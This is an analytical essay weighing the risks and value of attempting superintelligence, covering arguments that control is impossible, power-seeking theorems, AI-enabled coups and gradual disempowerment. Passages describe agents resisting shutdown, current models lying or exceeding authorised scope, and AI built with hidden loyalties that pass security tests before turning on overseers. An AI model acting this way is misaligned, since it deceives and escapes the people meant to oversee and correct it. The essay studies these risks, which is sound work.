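In September 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who did much to develop modern AI, said that a 10 per cent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade did not seem unreasonable, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. He added that "nobody knows how to estimate it".

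### Arguments that control is impossible

If controlling a superintelligence were impossible in principle, p would be close to zero at any launch date, regardless of survey results. There are several arguments for this conclusion, and they prove rather different things.

Yampolskiy gives a simple argument about obedience. If someone orders a perfectly obedient machine to disobey, it disobeys whether or not it carries out the order, so no machine can obey every order that someone could phrase. This is true, but it is also true of human employees, and employers can still direct them. Alignment is about what the overseers intend, and it is hard to say what anyone would intend by an order to disobey.

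A more serious argument starts from Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no general procedure can tell, for every computer program, whether it will eventually stop. Suppose someone had a checker that could tell, for every program, whether it would ever do harm. For any harmless calculation, someone could write a program that runs the calculation and then does something harmful if the calculation stops. This program does harm exactly when the calculation stops, so the checker could tell whether any calculation stops. Turing proved that impossible, so no such checker can exist. In 2021 Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues used reasoning of this kind to argue that nobody can guarantee the containment of a superintelligence. Rice's theorem extends the point to any non-trivial property of what a program computes, so defining "aligned" differently doesn't avoid the problem.

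The theorem rules out a checker that works on all programs, assuming that programs can use unlimited time and memory. Developers only need to establish that one particular system is aligned, and they can choose which system to build. Programmers have already proved that certain compilers and operating-system kernels meet their specifications, and they wrote those programs so that a proof would be feasible. Developers could also decline to run any system whose alignment a checker couldn't settle.

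Scher and colleagues point out that a modern model's behaviour comes from hundreds of billions or even trillions of numerical weights set by training, not from code that engineers write line by line. Nobody can say with certainty why a model made a particular choice or what it would do in a situation unlike its training. This is strong evidence against success at a hurried launch, but much weaker evidence that alignment is unsolvable, since researchers might learn to read the weights or find another way to build the system.

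Other results concern how to specify what people want. In 2018 Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed that behaviour alone cannot reveal a person's preferences. A man who keeps losing at chess may want to win and play badly, or he may want to lose and be good at losing, and his moves fit both descriptions. Any behaviour can be explained in opposite ways like this, so an AI that learned our wishes only by watching us could get them exactly backwards. The proof assumes that the observer knows nothing about how people choose. We infer one another's wishes by assuming that other people are somewhat like ourselves. The theorem implies that a developer would have to build some such assumption into the AI, but it doesn't rule out finding a good one.

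Kenneth Arrow proved that when there are at least three options, no method of turning individual rankings into a group ranking can do all of the following: accept any rankings people might have, respect unanimous preferences, compare two options without regard to the others, and avoid making one person a dictator. This is a difficulty for anyone who wants a superintelligence to serve humanity as a whole, but it doesn't lower p, because p leaves open whose wishes the system serves.

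The most troubling form of Yampolskiy's case is that a superintelligence would have to stay aligned for as long as it existed, through every change it made to itself. If the chance of failure were 0.1 per cent each year, the chance of getting through a thousand years without failure would be about 37 per cent (0.999^1,000), and for ten thousand years it would be close to zero. This assumes that the yearly risk never falls. If it started at 0.1 per cent and halved every century, the chance of never failing would be about 82 per cent, and a system that was aligned to begin with might well help to reduce the risk. The argument is a reason to count alignment as solved only if it lasts, and it may lower p a lot for people who expect the yearly risk to stay constant.

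None of these results gives a value for p. They rule out some kinds of guarantee, and someone who thinks a launch needs a guarantee could reasonably oppose it on that basis. An expected-value comparison doesn't require a guarantee, and in the standard example it favours launching once p reaches 14 per cent.

### Arguments that the danger is overstated

Many sceptics of AI risk aren't arguing about p. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) reconstructs three objections common in the media. One is the "Distraction Argument", which holds that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as misinformation and loss of privacy, and benefits the companies responsible. Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence for some of its steps. For instance, investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold to $25.2 billion, but the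 success of ChatGPT explains that growth better than fear of extinction does. Even if the argument were sound, it would be about where to direct attention and wouldn't change the chance that alignment is solved.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell does make a claim about p. She doesn't believe that a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values, such as not killing everyone. The philosopher David Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) gives the most careful argument in this direction.

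He challenges the argument that misaligned AI will lead to human disempowerment. In the version he takes from Joe Carlsmith, powerful AI agents will become feasible by 2070, and people will have strong incentives to build them. Aligned agents will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive enough to deploy. Some of the misaligned agents will seek power over humans, and their power-seeking will grow until humanity has lost all its power, which will be an existential catastrophe. The argument relies heavily on "instrumental convergence", Bostrom's thesis that some things, including power, are useful for almost any goal, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

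Thorstad accepts that power is useful for many goals but denies that agents will therefore pursue it by any means. Money would help him with many of his goals, he says, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. To conclude that humanity loses everything, the argument needs a much stronger premise, which he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue certain things so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose its power.

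One route to that premise starts from misalignment. AI systems do learn goals their designers didn't intend. Researchers rewarded one agent for having few visibly dry tomatoes, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. They trained another to open chests with keys, and it learned to collect keys and ignore the chests. Thorstad replies that misalignment comes in degrees. A system that valued green tea slightly too highly would be misaligned but no cause for fear. These examples also come from very simple systems. When he asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model that was already far from the best, whether it would give everybody tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

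That last piece of evidence is weak because, as Thorstad notes elsewhere in the paper, a system that wanted to disempower humanity would be unlikely to tell us. A system can also know what people consider wrong without caring about it, like the employee in Aguirre's comparison. Thorstad's point about degrees is stronger.

The other route is mathematical. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved theorems that seem to show that most agents will seek power. They define a position's power, roughly, as how well an agent could expect to do from there, averaged over the goals it might have. They then shuffle the values that an agent attaches to different states of the world, and show that under most shuffles a position with more options is at least as powerful as one with fewer.

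A small example, not taken from Turner and colleagues, shows how the counting works. An agent can shut down, which is one state, or keep running and settle in any of nine others. If we assign ten different values to the ten states in every possible order, shutdown gets the highest value in one tenth of the orders. In the rest, the agent does better by staying on. Turner and colleagues conclude that agents of this sort would generally stop us from deactivating them, and conjecture that they would accumulate resources at others' expense.

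Thorstad objects that avoiding shutdown matters mainly if the agent already wants something that would ruin us, and the theorems don't show that it would. Thorstad also argues that the danger would be easy to remove. Designers could replace the single shutdown state with a "Dreamland" of, say, 90 harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and from which it can never leave. The agent's most valued state would then be in Dreamland in 90 cases out of 99, so by the theorems' reasoning most agents would go there. If that seems implausible because a clever agent would see that all 90 states are much alike, then counting states is also a poor guide to what agents would do about shutdown.

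His third objection is that real agents don't get their values by shuffling. His upbringing and capacity to learn have a lot to do with why he would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. It isn't a matter of luck, even though there are many more ways to harm her than to help her. He thinks the same would be true of a superintelligence with a good, though far from perfect, ability to learn morality from good but imperfect data.

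The main disagreement between Thorstad and MIRI is whether training reliably instils roughly the values its designers aim at. If it does, the shuffles in the theorems are irrelevant. If it instils whatever goals happen to produce good scores, an agent's values are partly a matter of luck, and the theorems are a fair warning. Thorstad claims only that the leading arguments don't establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. Showing that an argument for danger is incomplete doesn't show that the danger is small, so p remains wherever the rest of a person's evidence puts it.

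His point about degrees of misalignment also affects the calculation by raising M above zero. Suppose one misaligned system in five is only slightly off, like the tea enthusiast, and leaves a world worth 5, while the rest kill everyone. Then M = 0.2 × 5 = 1, the same value as the tool-only world. The break-even probability falls from 14 per cent to zero, so any chance of alignment would make the attempt worth more than refusing. The one-in-five figure is invented, and someone who agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares would put it near zero.

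### Evidence from present systems

Scher and colleagues argue that current alignment methods fail on problems that ought to be much easier than aligning a superintelligence. Users can still get leading models to produce material that developers try to prevent, and some models exploit loopholes in their tasks or lie to users. Thorstad could accept these failures and reply that none comes close to an attempt to take control of humanity.

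A case from September 2026 can support either reading. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, relayed a report that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within the scope its users authorised. A leading company with strong commercial reasons to make its model keep to those limits had failed to do so. On the other hand, its testers noticed the problem and the company held the model back. That supports optimism to the extent that we expect a more capable system to misbehave where testers can see it.

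People close to the work have also changed their views. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, now sees "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

The main hope for a hurried launch is that AI systems will do the alignment research themselves. Anthropic published a study of automated alignment researchers in August 2026, and OpenAI has had plans along these lines since 2023. If this worked, it could fit decades of research into the time before a launch, which would bring the probability of solving alignment in a hurry closer to the probability after a long delay. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) questions the plan unless it also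 leaves the people in charge with enough understanding to decide. Systems that can speed up alignment research can presumably also speed up the rest of AI research, which would bring the launch forward.

None of this measures p for a superintelligence, because there has never been one and so there is no record of successes and failures to count. Scher and colleagues expect the hardest problems to appear only in systems so capable that humanity couldn't recover from a mistake. Experience with weaker systems therefore wouldn't reveal them. Developers write safety cases to argue that a system is safe to deploy. Barrett and colleagues say these arguments can rest on direct measurements of the system when uncertainty is low, but have to rest on theory when it is very high, as in their trial analysis of Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that superintelligence would kill everyone.

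Today's evidence should still change p, but it may do so by less than the headlines suggest. Suppose someone thinks a hurried launch has an even chance of being aligned. He expects faults like Astra's in 90 per cent of the worlds where the later launch goes wrong and in 70 per cent of the worlds where it goes right, because early systems have faults in any case. Learning of the fault lowers his p from 0.5 to 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.45), or about 0.44. To lower it much further, he would have to believe that such faults are rare on the way to success, which nobody can check because nobody has seen a success yet.

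### Why p and G belong together

Even someone with a defensible estimate of p can't simply multiply it by a separate estimate of how good success would be, because the two are correlated. The economist Charles Jones observes in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) that AI seems most dangerous in the worlds where it could raise living standards most. This is probably because a system that can outthink every scientist can cure more diseases than a less capable one, but is also harder to supervise and does more damage if its goals are wrong.

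If we ignore misuse (h = 0) and assume misalignment is worth nothing (M = 0), an attempt is worth p × G. Suppose we don't know which of two equally likely worlds we live in. In the first, superintelligence is a moderate improvement and fairly easy to align, with G = 3 and p = 0.9. In the second, it is a huge improvement and very hard to align, with G = 17 and p = 0.1.

| World | Chance | G | p | p × G |
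|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0.5 | 3 | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| Spectacular | 0.5 | 17 | 0.1 | 1.7 |
| Average | | 10 | 0.5 | 2.2 |

The average G is 10 and the average p is 0.5, as in the standard example, so their product is 5. The true expected value is the average of the last column, 0.5 × 2.7 + 0.5 × 1.7 = 2.2, and the spectacular world contributes less to it than the moderate one.

The average of a product is the product of the averages plus the covariance, which measures how the two quantities vary together. Here p is 0.4 above its average when G is 7 below, and 0.4 below when G is 7 above. The product of these deviations is −2.8 in both cases, so the covariance is −2.8 and the average of pG is 5 − 2.8 = 2.2.

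If the tool-only world is worth 1, the corrected loss is 1.2, whereas using the separate averages gives 4. If it is worth 3, the averages favour the attempt by 2, but the correct calculation favours refusing by 0.8. Someone could therefore have the average p and the average G exactly right and still choose the wrong policy.

In real arguments the mistake is often worse, because the two numbers come from different people. Besides the dominance and extinction camps, Amadori and colleagues describe a "replacement doctrine", whose supporters expect AI to take over many human tasks and speed up science without transforming or ending civilisation. They would give a low risk of extinction and a modest G. If researchers who think like this pull down the average risk in a survey, the reassuring p belongs with their modest G. Multiplying it by a visionary's G instead, 0.9 × 17 in the example, makes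 the attempt seem worth 15.3, about seven times its true value.

Jones offers the correlation as a judgement, without measuring it, and it could run the other way. Perhaps a very capable system would be good at helping its makers align it, as those who hope for automated research suppose, or perhaps careful societies would tend to succeed both at alignment and at securing its benefits. If the two values of p are swapped, so that the spectacular world has a 90 per cent chance of alignment, the expected value rises to 0.5 × 15.3 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 7.8. The average value is still 10 and the average p is still 0.5, so their product is still 5. Anyone who quotes a p should therefore say which kind of superintelligence it is for, and multiply it only by the value of that kind.

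## Misuse and concentrated power if alignment succeeds

Even if engineers solve alignment, the outcome depends on whose intentions the system serves. The standard example accounts for this with a 0.3 chance of capture or misuse (h) and a value of 0.5 for the world that follows (C), but includes no justification for either number.

An aligned system can lead to a bad outcome in at least three ways. A user can set out to kill a great many people with its help. A small group can use the system to take power and keep it. Or people can gradually give up their influence to systems that each do as they are told, until they have none left.

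### Mass harm by users

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect AI that can replace human researchers to produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade. New weapons would arrive as fast as new medicines, and an AI that obeys its users would design either on request.

One of their examples is a deadly drone the size of a large beetle. They calculate that one for every person on Earth would fit inside a single large aircraft hangar, so somebody could build the whole swarm quickly and in secret. They give the volume of a 4 by 4 by 2 centimetre box as 16 cubic centimetres when it is 32, but the swarm would still just fit, since eight billion boxes take up 256,000 cubic metres and their example hangar holds about 260,000. Another example is atomically precise manufacturing, a hypothetical way of assembling objects molecule by molecule.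 It could print medicines, but also "mirrored" bacteria, against which the human immune system has little defence.

New technology can protect people too. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest germ-killing ultraviolet light in indoor spaces, stockpiles of protective equipment, and systems that spot new pathogens early. They still think a technology explosion would significantly raise the yearly risk of a global catastrophe for many years. That is a judgement about whether attackers or defenders would gain more, and they don't put a number on it.

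Restricting access to an aligned superintelligence makes a mass killing less likely and a coup more likely. If one person in a hundred million would attempt a mass killing given the means (an invented rate), a system open to a billion people has ten such users. Developers can train it to refuse them, but then it follows the developers' intentions over its users'. The fewer people who can command it without restrictions, the easier it is for those few to take power. An estimate of h therefore has to assume the same level of access for both risks.

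States can also do mass harm, and an attempt to build superintelligence may provoke them. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that a race between the United States and China would risk a rival overtaking the country that started it, a war, and humanity losing control of the AI. A state that feared its rival was about to neutralise its nuclear weapons could be quick to fire in a crisis, even if the fear was mistaken. The political scientist James Fearon, whom they cite, doubts that superintelligence could defeat the countermeasures available to a nuclear power.

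A war over the race could break out before anyone launched a superintelligence, so it belongs to neither p nor h, and the calculation needs an extra branch for it. If the race had a 5 per cent chance of causing a war that left nothing of value, the attempt in the standard example would be worth about 3.4 instead of 3.575.

### Seizing power without anyone's cooperation

A dictator today needs soldiers who will fire on crowds, officials who will carry out his orders and backers who won't defect, and any of them can abandon him. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI would remove this check. Once AI systems can do the work of soldiers, police and civil servants, whoever commands the systems won't need other people's cooperation, and a very small group could take over even an established democracy.

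"AI-Enabled Coups" describes three ways a small group could use AI to seize power. Military or government leaders could replace their staff with AI systems loyal to them alone. The head of an AI project could build in a hidden loyalty, so that military robots pass every security test and later turn on the government that bought them. Or a few insiders could keep for themselves AI that far outperforms everyone else at strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design, and use it to gain power until nobody can stop them. All three depend on alignment, because a system that didn't reliably pursue its master's aims would be a poor tool for a coup.

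A group might not even need a coup if its economy grew fast enough. MacAskill and Moorhouse give a toy example in which growth itself keeps speeding up. Suppose an economy's size at time t is e^(t²), and a leading group is one unit of time ahead of everyone else on the same curve. Its size relative to the others is then

e^((t+1)² − t²) = e^(2t+1).

The leader is about 2.7 times as large as its followers at t = 0, 20 times at t = 1 and 150 times at t = 2. With ordinary exponential growth, e^t, the ratio would stay at 2.7. The example assumes that the followers never catch up by copying, but Rendall and colleagues note that some analysts expect espionage to make any lead short-lived.

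Regimes have usually ended when supporters changed sides or rulers died. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a regime could keep a snapshot of a perfectly loyal AI model and keep replacing its workforce with fresh copies. The regime's values could then persist through exact copying, and the copies would also carry out its orders, which is why C can be so much worse than an ordinary dictatorship.

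Fear of such a regime can be a reason to race to build superintelligence as well as a reason to refuse to build it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who in 2024 urged the United States to compete fiercely to stay ahead, worried that superintelligence could make totalitarian rule last. Rendall and colleagues call this fear reasonable because such a system could aid coercion and manipulation. They disagree with his remedy because an American monopoly could also empower dictators inside the United States. Their brief discussion of totalitarianism gives no probability, but their objection doesn't depend on one, since winning a race changes who might capture the system without ruling out capture.

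They also expect leaders to demand AI that serves them rather than humanity, and expect states that don't seek power to lose influence to states that do. If that is right, those who would use a superintelligence well are less likely than others to control it, and an estimate of h that assumes a typical decent government will be too low.

### Losing influence without a seizure

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could lose control of its future without a coup, a rebellion or a sudden jump in what AI can do. Its premise is that economies and governments serve people fairly well at present, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these institutions can't run without human work.

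A consumer can reliably buy coffee because everyone in the supply chain, from the farmer to the barista, is paid to provide it, whether or not they care about her. She can pay them because somebody values her work too. In the United States, consumer spending accounts for about 70 per cent of GDP, and labour's share of income has stayed around 60 per cent for over a century. If AI becomes cheaper than human workers in nearly every job, most wages disappear, and businesses have less and less reason to produce what people want.

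Competition would drive the change, because a firm that insists on human oversight of every decision loses to a firm that doesn't. A government funded by taxes on AI profits instead of its citizens' wages has little incentive to keep those citizens represented. Citizens could in principle use the state to protect their place in the economy, but the companies that gain from replacing them would have more money each year to influence it. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that methods of aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions are "not sufficient". This scenario belongs under h even though nobody captures or misuses anything in the ordinary sense, because each system is aligned and the result is still not the good ending.

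How bad disempowerment is depends on its degree. In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people stay rich through share ownership or government payments but no longer decide what the economy is for. In absolute disempowerment, machines outbid them for land, energy and raw materials until they struggle to meet basic needs. Absolute disempowerment could end in extinction, with a value near zero. Relative disempowerment might be worth 3 in the standard example, far below the good outcome but better than the tool-only world, so it reduces the gain from an attempt but isn't a reason to refuse one. Not everyone would agree with that ranking. *Against Agents as an Approach to Aligned Transformative AI*, a hastily written Effective Altruism Forum post by a contributor who values autonomy highly, says that creating even aligned superintelligent agents would, with high probability,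 be "a kind of existential catastrophe".

The main objection to the gradual scenario is that people would resist it. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that would slow the process. In his view, they describe a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, whereas real societies interpret what is happening to them, organise and change course. He borrows historian Alex Roland's image of technology as an open door, which people still have to decide to walk through. Just as a bank fails if enough customers believe it will, people who believe that AI is about to displace them may act long before it does.

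Kulveit and colleagues anticipate part of this, answering that people might not manage to notice and coordinate because economic pressure spreads to politics and culture. The disagreement is largely about timing. Strikes have worked because employers needed the strikers, and strikes would stop working once employers no longer needed them. Jedlička's history is relevant if resistance comes early, but the conditions behind it would no longer hold if resistance came late. He expects the anticipation of advanced AI to cause major social conflict, possibly before the technology arrives, and he doesn't claim that resistance would end well. His criticism shifts some probability from a smooth, unopposed decline to violent upheaval as well as to successful reform.

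### Whether aligned superintelligence would solve the rest

Many people who expect superintelligence would set h close to zero. They think that if alignment fails, humanity loses its future and no other problem matters, and that if it succeeds, people can ask the aligned system to solve the other problems, from bioweapons to bad government. In the formula, A would then equal G. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe this view in order to reject it.

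A superintelligence could design defences against engineered diseases, so the world would have little reason to work hard on them now if such a system were close. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that this holds for drug discovery, where AI's efforts would soon swamp early manual searching. They also see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology, which will probably come late. They suggest that AI could also settle disputes that people can't. For example, rival governments could send AI negotiators that exchange secrets, report only the agreed deal and forget the rest.

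MacAskill and Moorhouse think a problem can't be left for superintelligence to solve if it arrives first or can only be solved beforehand. Seizure of power is the clearest case. A group could use AI of intermediate ability to take over a country or a company. The group would then control superintelligence when it came, so nobody else could ask it to restore the balance of power. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this danger probably comes earlier than an AI takeover, since AI systems could take over more easily with help from willing people who already had some power.

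Other solutions depend on reaching agreement before anyone knows who will win. At that stage, the United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the world's power and resources to a 20 per cent chance of having all of it, so both could gain from a binding promise to share. Once one of them has superintelligence, it has no reason to make that promise. The same goes for citizens of one country, who may almost all agree today that no small group should ever control the government.

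Institutions also work slowly. Politicians serve terms of several years, treaties take years to negotiate, and norms on autonomous weapons are forming now. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the last century compressed into ten years, which would have shortened the Cuban missile crisis to 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would have been "filled with far more risks". Better advice would help such leaders if they were able and willing to use it, but people would still make the decisions.

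The reply is convincing for some problems and much less so for others. Almost everybody wants to cure cancer, so it matters little whose superintelligence finds the cure. When the problem is a conflict over who should rule, a system aligned with one side solves the problem only for that side. The optimists could answer that developers should align the system with humanity instead, so that it refuses to help with a coup. MacAskill and Moorhouse want something similar, with developers working out in advance what an AI should do if, for example, a president gives an order that may conflict with the constitution. But the leaders in the best position to write those rules may prefer an AI that obeys their orders. Even if alignment is solved, whether h is near zero depends on which kind of AI they choose.

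### Would anyone hold the power?

Aguirre, whose case for tool AI appears earlier, doubts that anyone could capture a superintelligence. In *Control Inversion*, he argues that superintelligent agents would absorb power, not grant it. He defines meaningful human control as people's ability to understand the system, change its goals, limit its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency.

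His first argument against having all this is that control is inherently adversarial, because it sets people against something faster, more strategic and more capable than they are. That may be true of a system with its own aims, but it is less obviously true of one that shares its overseers' aims. His second argument is that human control would mean little even with perfect alignment, because people couldn't keep up with a mind so much faster and deeper than their own.

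If Aguirre is right, a ruler who launches a superintelligence expecting to command it will fail to control it. Most of the outcomes counted as capture in h should then be counted as misaligned instead. The exception is a system that escapes its ruler's control but keeps doing what he wanted, which is still aligned under the definition used here.

In the standard example, 50 of every 100 launches are misaligned, 35 go well and 15 end in capture. Suppose ten of those 15 captures are really losses of control. The misaligned cases then rise to 60, so p falls from 0.5 to 0.4, and h falls from 0.3 to 0.125. The value of the attempt barely changes, falling from 3.575 to 3.525. If capture were worth −5, the value would instead rise from 2.75 to 3.25, because the example values extinction at zero, which is better than −5.

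But well-intentioned launches would also sometimes end in loss of control. If they did so at the same two-thirds rate, p would fall to about 0.17 and the corrected loss would fall from 2.575 to 0.19. Aguirre's claim weakens the case for an attempt mostly by lowering p in this way.

A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* gives another reason to think that attempts to seize power raise the chance of misalignment. A plotter has to trust AI systems to seize power for him and can't easily have other people check them while they do it, so a misaligned system could very easily take that power for itself. The commenter adds that if the systems did hand him the country, this would be some evidence that alignment was working.

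Aguirre's claim could also change what power-seekers do. The ruler who launched at a 12 per cent chance of alignment, because capture was worth 10 to him, would lower his estimate to 4 per cent if he believed that two thirds of apparent successes were illusory. The attempt would then be worth 0.4 to him, less than the tool-only world, so he would not launch.

### Counting only the excess

People would misuse AI in a tool-only world too. Governments already use it for video surveillance, and narrow tools might help somebody design a pathogen. The corrected loss compares two futures, so only misuse risk beyond what the tool-only world would have should count against attempting superintelligence.

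To see how this works, let t be the chance that the tool-only world itself ends in capture or misuse, and suppose for simplicity that this is as bad as capture after an attempt, with value C. Let T₀ be the value of a tool-only world where nothing of the kind happens. The tool-only world is then worth

T = (1 − t)T₀ + tC.

Substituting this into the corrected loss and collecting the terms in C gives

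L = p(1 − h)G + (1 − p)M − (1 − t)T₀ + (ph − t)C.

Let ph be the chance of the bad ending if superintelligence is attempted, and t the chance if it is not. The bad ending counts against an attempt only to the extent that ph exceeds t. If t is larger, refusing makes that ending more likely.

Suppose T₀ = 1, C = −5 and t = 0.1, with the other values as in the standard example. The attempt has a 15 per cent chance of capture, only five percentage points more than refusal. The tool-only world is worth 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, so the corrected loss is 2.75 − 0.4 = 2.35. Counting all of the attempt's misuse risk but assuming the tool-only world has none would give 2.75 − 1 = 1.75. The opposite mistake is to lower T to account for misuse in the tool-only world and then subtract the same risk from h, which counts it twice.

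This correction matters most for gradual disempowerment, because Kulveit and colleagues argue that incremental improvements in AI could cause it without superintelligence. If tools became good enough to replace most workers, much of the same disempowerment could happen even if superintelligence were forgone. How much would depend on what was banned. Aguirre's limits on autonomy and generality would leave more work to people than a ban on superintelligence alone. The risk of a seizure of power is also only partly excess, because AI of intermediate ability might be enough for a coup, though perhaps not for one that lasts indefinitely. A full estimate of t would also include any tyranny that came from enforcing the ban.

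### How bad capture would be

The answer also depends heavily on C. If alignment is certain, the attempt is worth A, and it beats the tool-only world only as long as h stays below

(G − T) / (G − C).

With C = 0.5, this is the earlier limit of about 0.95. With C = −5, it is 9 / 15, or 0.6. The table keeps all other values from the standard example.

| Value of capture, C | h above which refusing is better, if p = 1 | Break-even p*, if h = 0.3 | Corrected loss L, if p = 0.5 and h = 0.3 |
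|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | none | 0.12 | 3.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.14 | 2.575 |
| −5 | 0.60 | 0.18 | 1.75 |
| −20 | 0.30 | 1.00 | −0.5 |

At C = 5, the captured world is better than the tool-only world, so no amount of misuse can reverse the conclusion. At C = −5, the required chance of alignment rises only from 14 to 18 per cent. At C = −20, the attempt is no better than refusing even if alignment is certain.

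Mancur Olson's work on human autocrats gives a reason to think that rulers might not be so bad. A ruler who expects to stay in power has a stake in what his subjects produce, so he will take only part of it if he values future income enough. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson 2026) applies this idea to a misaligned superintelligence, so the paper bears directly on M. Suppose the subjects produce 100 a year if the ruler takes 40, and nothing ever again if he takes everything once. If he values next year's income at 90 per cent of this year's, taking 40 every year is worth 40 / (1 − 0.9) = 400 to him, against 100 for taking everything now. If he values it at only 50 per cent, taking 40 every year is worth 80, so he takes everything.

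Thompson finds other restraints as well. People may be able to flee to a rival superintelligence, which gives each superintelligence a reason not to take too much from them. Even a superintelligence with no long-term stake in humanity might pay in advance for goods if people threatened to produce only enough to live on. He concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if the system is short-sighted and humans can neither punish it nor flee.

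Olson's argument assumes that the ruler wants something that people make or own and can't get it more cheaply elsewhere. Davidson et al. and Kulveit et al. worry about a world in which he can get it more cheaply from machines. If machines grow the food, mine the metals and staff the army, his subjects' output is worth nothing to him, and a patient ruler has no more reason than a short-sighted one to keep them well. He might still look after them out of kindness or vanity, or to keep a promise, but he would not have the incentive Olson describes.

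C can be far below zero only if a captured world is worse than one with no people at all. Neglect alone might not make it that bad, but lasting, deliberate cruelty could, and so could the mistreatment of digital minds, which MacAskill and Moorhouse list among the hardest problems ahead. Nobody knows whether future AI systems will be conscious, and their owners would profit from designing them for output regardless of their welfare. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare them to factory-farmed chickens, of which farms slaughter more than 70 billion a year. If such minds can suffer, they could greatly outnumber the humans in a captured world, and they might also suffer in some worlds that look like the good ending.

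C is an average over the three routes, which lead to very different worlds. Suppose each route has a 10 per cent chance, given alignment, and that a mass killing leaves a world worth 0, a lasting tyranny one worth −1.5, and a comfortable loss of influence one worth 3. C is then 0.5, the value in the standard example. If the tyranny is worth −18 instead, C falls to −5. Two people can therefore agree on h and on how each route would unfold, but disagree about whether to make the attempt because one thinks a permanent tyranny would be twelve times as bad as the other does.

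## How much better the good outcome would have to be

When Bostrom compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it, the tolerable risk of death (100 per cent minus p\*) depends on how much superintelligence would improve medicine. In the optimistic case, success raises remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400, and the tolerable risk is 97 per cent. In the modest case, success adds only 20 years, and the tolerable risk is 33 per cent.

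Someone who thinks alignment has an even chance should therefore launch in the optimistic case and refuse in the modest one. Whether the corrected loss is positive or negative depends on the ratio of A to T as much as on p, and published estimates of that ratio range from barely above 1 to hundreds of millions.

### Extra years of life

The 97 per cent limit depends on valuing a life of 1,400 years at exactly 35 times a life of 40. Bostrom doubts that most people see it that way. Few, he says, would accept a coin toss that doubled their remaining years on heads and killed them on tails. He therefore tries a curve with diminishing returns, on which the value of x years of life is proportional to x^(1 − γ). The larger γ is, the less each further year adds. Health economists who have fitted such curves typically find exponents between 0.65 and 0.85, and he takes 0.74 (γ = 0.26) as his main case.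 On that curve, doubling a life multiplies its value by 2^0.74, or about 1.67. The coin toss is then worth about 0.84 of what a person already has, so they would decline it unless heads multiplied their remaining years by at least about two and a half.

Bostrom applies the curve to his models of when to launch, with modest effect. Immediate launch is best in fewer cases, the best waiting times grow, and the risk at the best launch date falls somewhat. The choice between launching now and never launching shows why. The ratio of 35 becomes 35^0.74, or about 13.9, so p\* rises from 3 to 7 per cent and the tolerable risk falls from 97 to 93 per cent. In the modest case, the tolerable risk falls from 33 to 26 per cent. Lowering it from 97 to 50 per cent would take an exponent of about 0.2, far below the range that the health economists found. The patient in the earlier example, who valued thirty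 years at only 1.8 times ten, had an exponent of about 0.54, so even he would tolerate a risk of about 85 per cent for 1,400 years. Nobody in those studies was choosing between 40 years and 1,400, though, so applying the curve to such long lives is an extrapolation.

Discounting makes much more difference. If someone values each year of life 3 per cent less than the year before, the value of a life is 1 / (death rate + 0.03). Forty years then count as 18.2, and 1,400 years count as only 32.6, because years after the first century add almost nothing. The ratio drops from 35 to 1.8, and the tolerable risk drops to 44 per cent. Bostrom's main case also assumes that life after a successful launch is twice as good, which doubles the ratio to 3.6. Adding diminishing returns lowers it to about 2.6, for a p\* of 39 per cent and a tolerable risk of 61 per cent. So a person's attitude to the far future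 matters more here than their aversion to gambles, and someone who doesn't discount years for coming later will stay near the original 97 per cent.

As a check, Bostrom also uses an exponential curve, which levels off completely. It fits the data less well than the power curve, and it can imply a much lower tolerable risk when the possible gain is very large. With his setting, even an endless life is worth only about 6.8 times as much as 40 years, so no medical breakthrough could raise the tolerable risk above 85 per cent.

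### Extra consumption

Jones's results depend mostly on a ceiling of that kind. In his analysis, the main benefit is higher consumption, meaning what people can spend on goods and services. He imagines a technology that people can run for as many years as they like. Each year of use raises consumption by 10 per cent, five times the growth that the United States has averaged over the past 150 years, and carries a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone. He says he made up the 1 per cent for illustration. To keep the problem simple, he assumes that all the growth and danger arrive at once and that the survivors live at the new level of consumption for ever.

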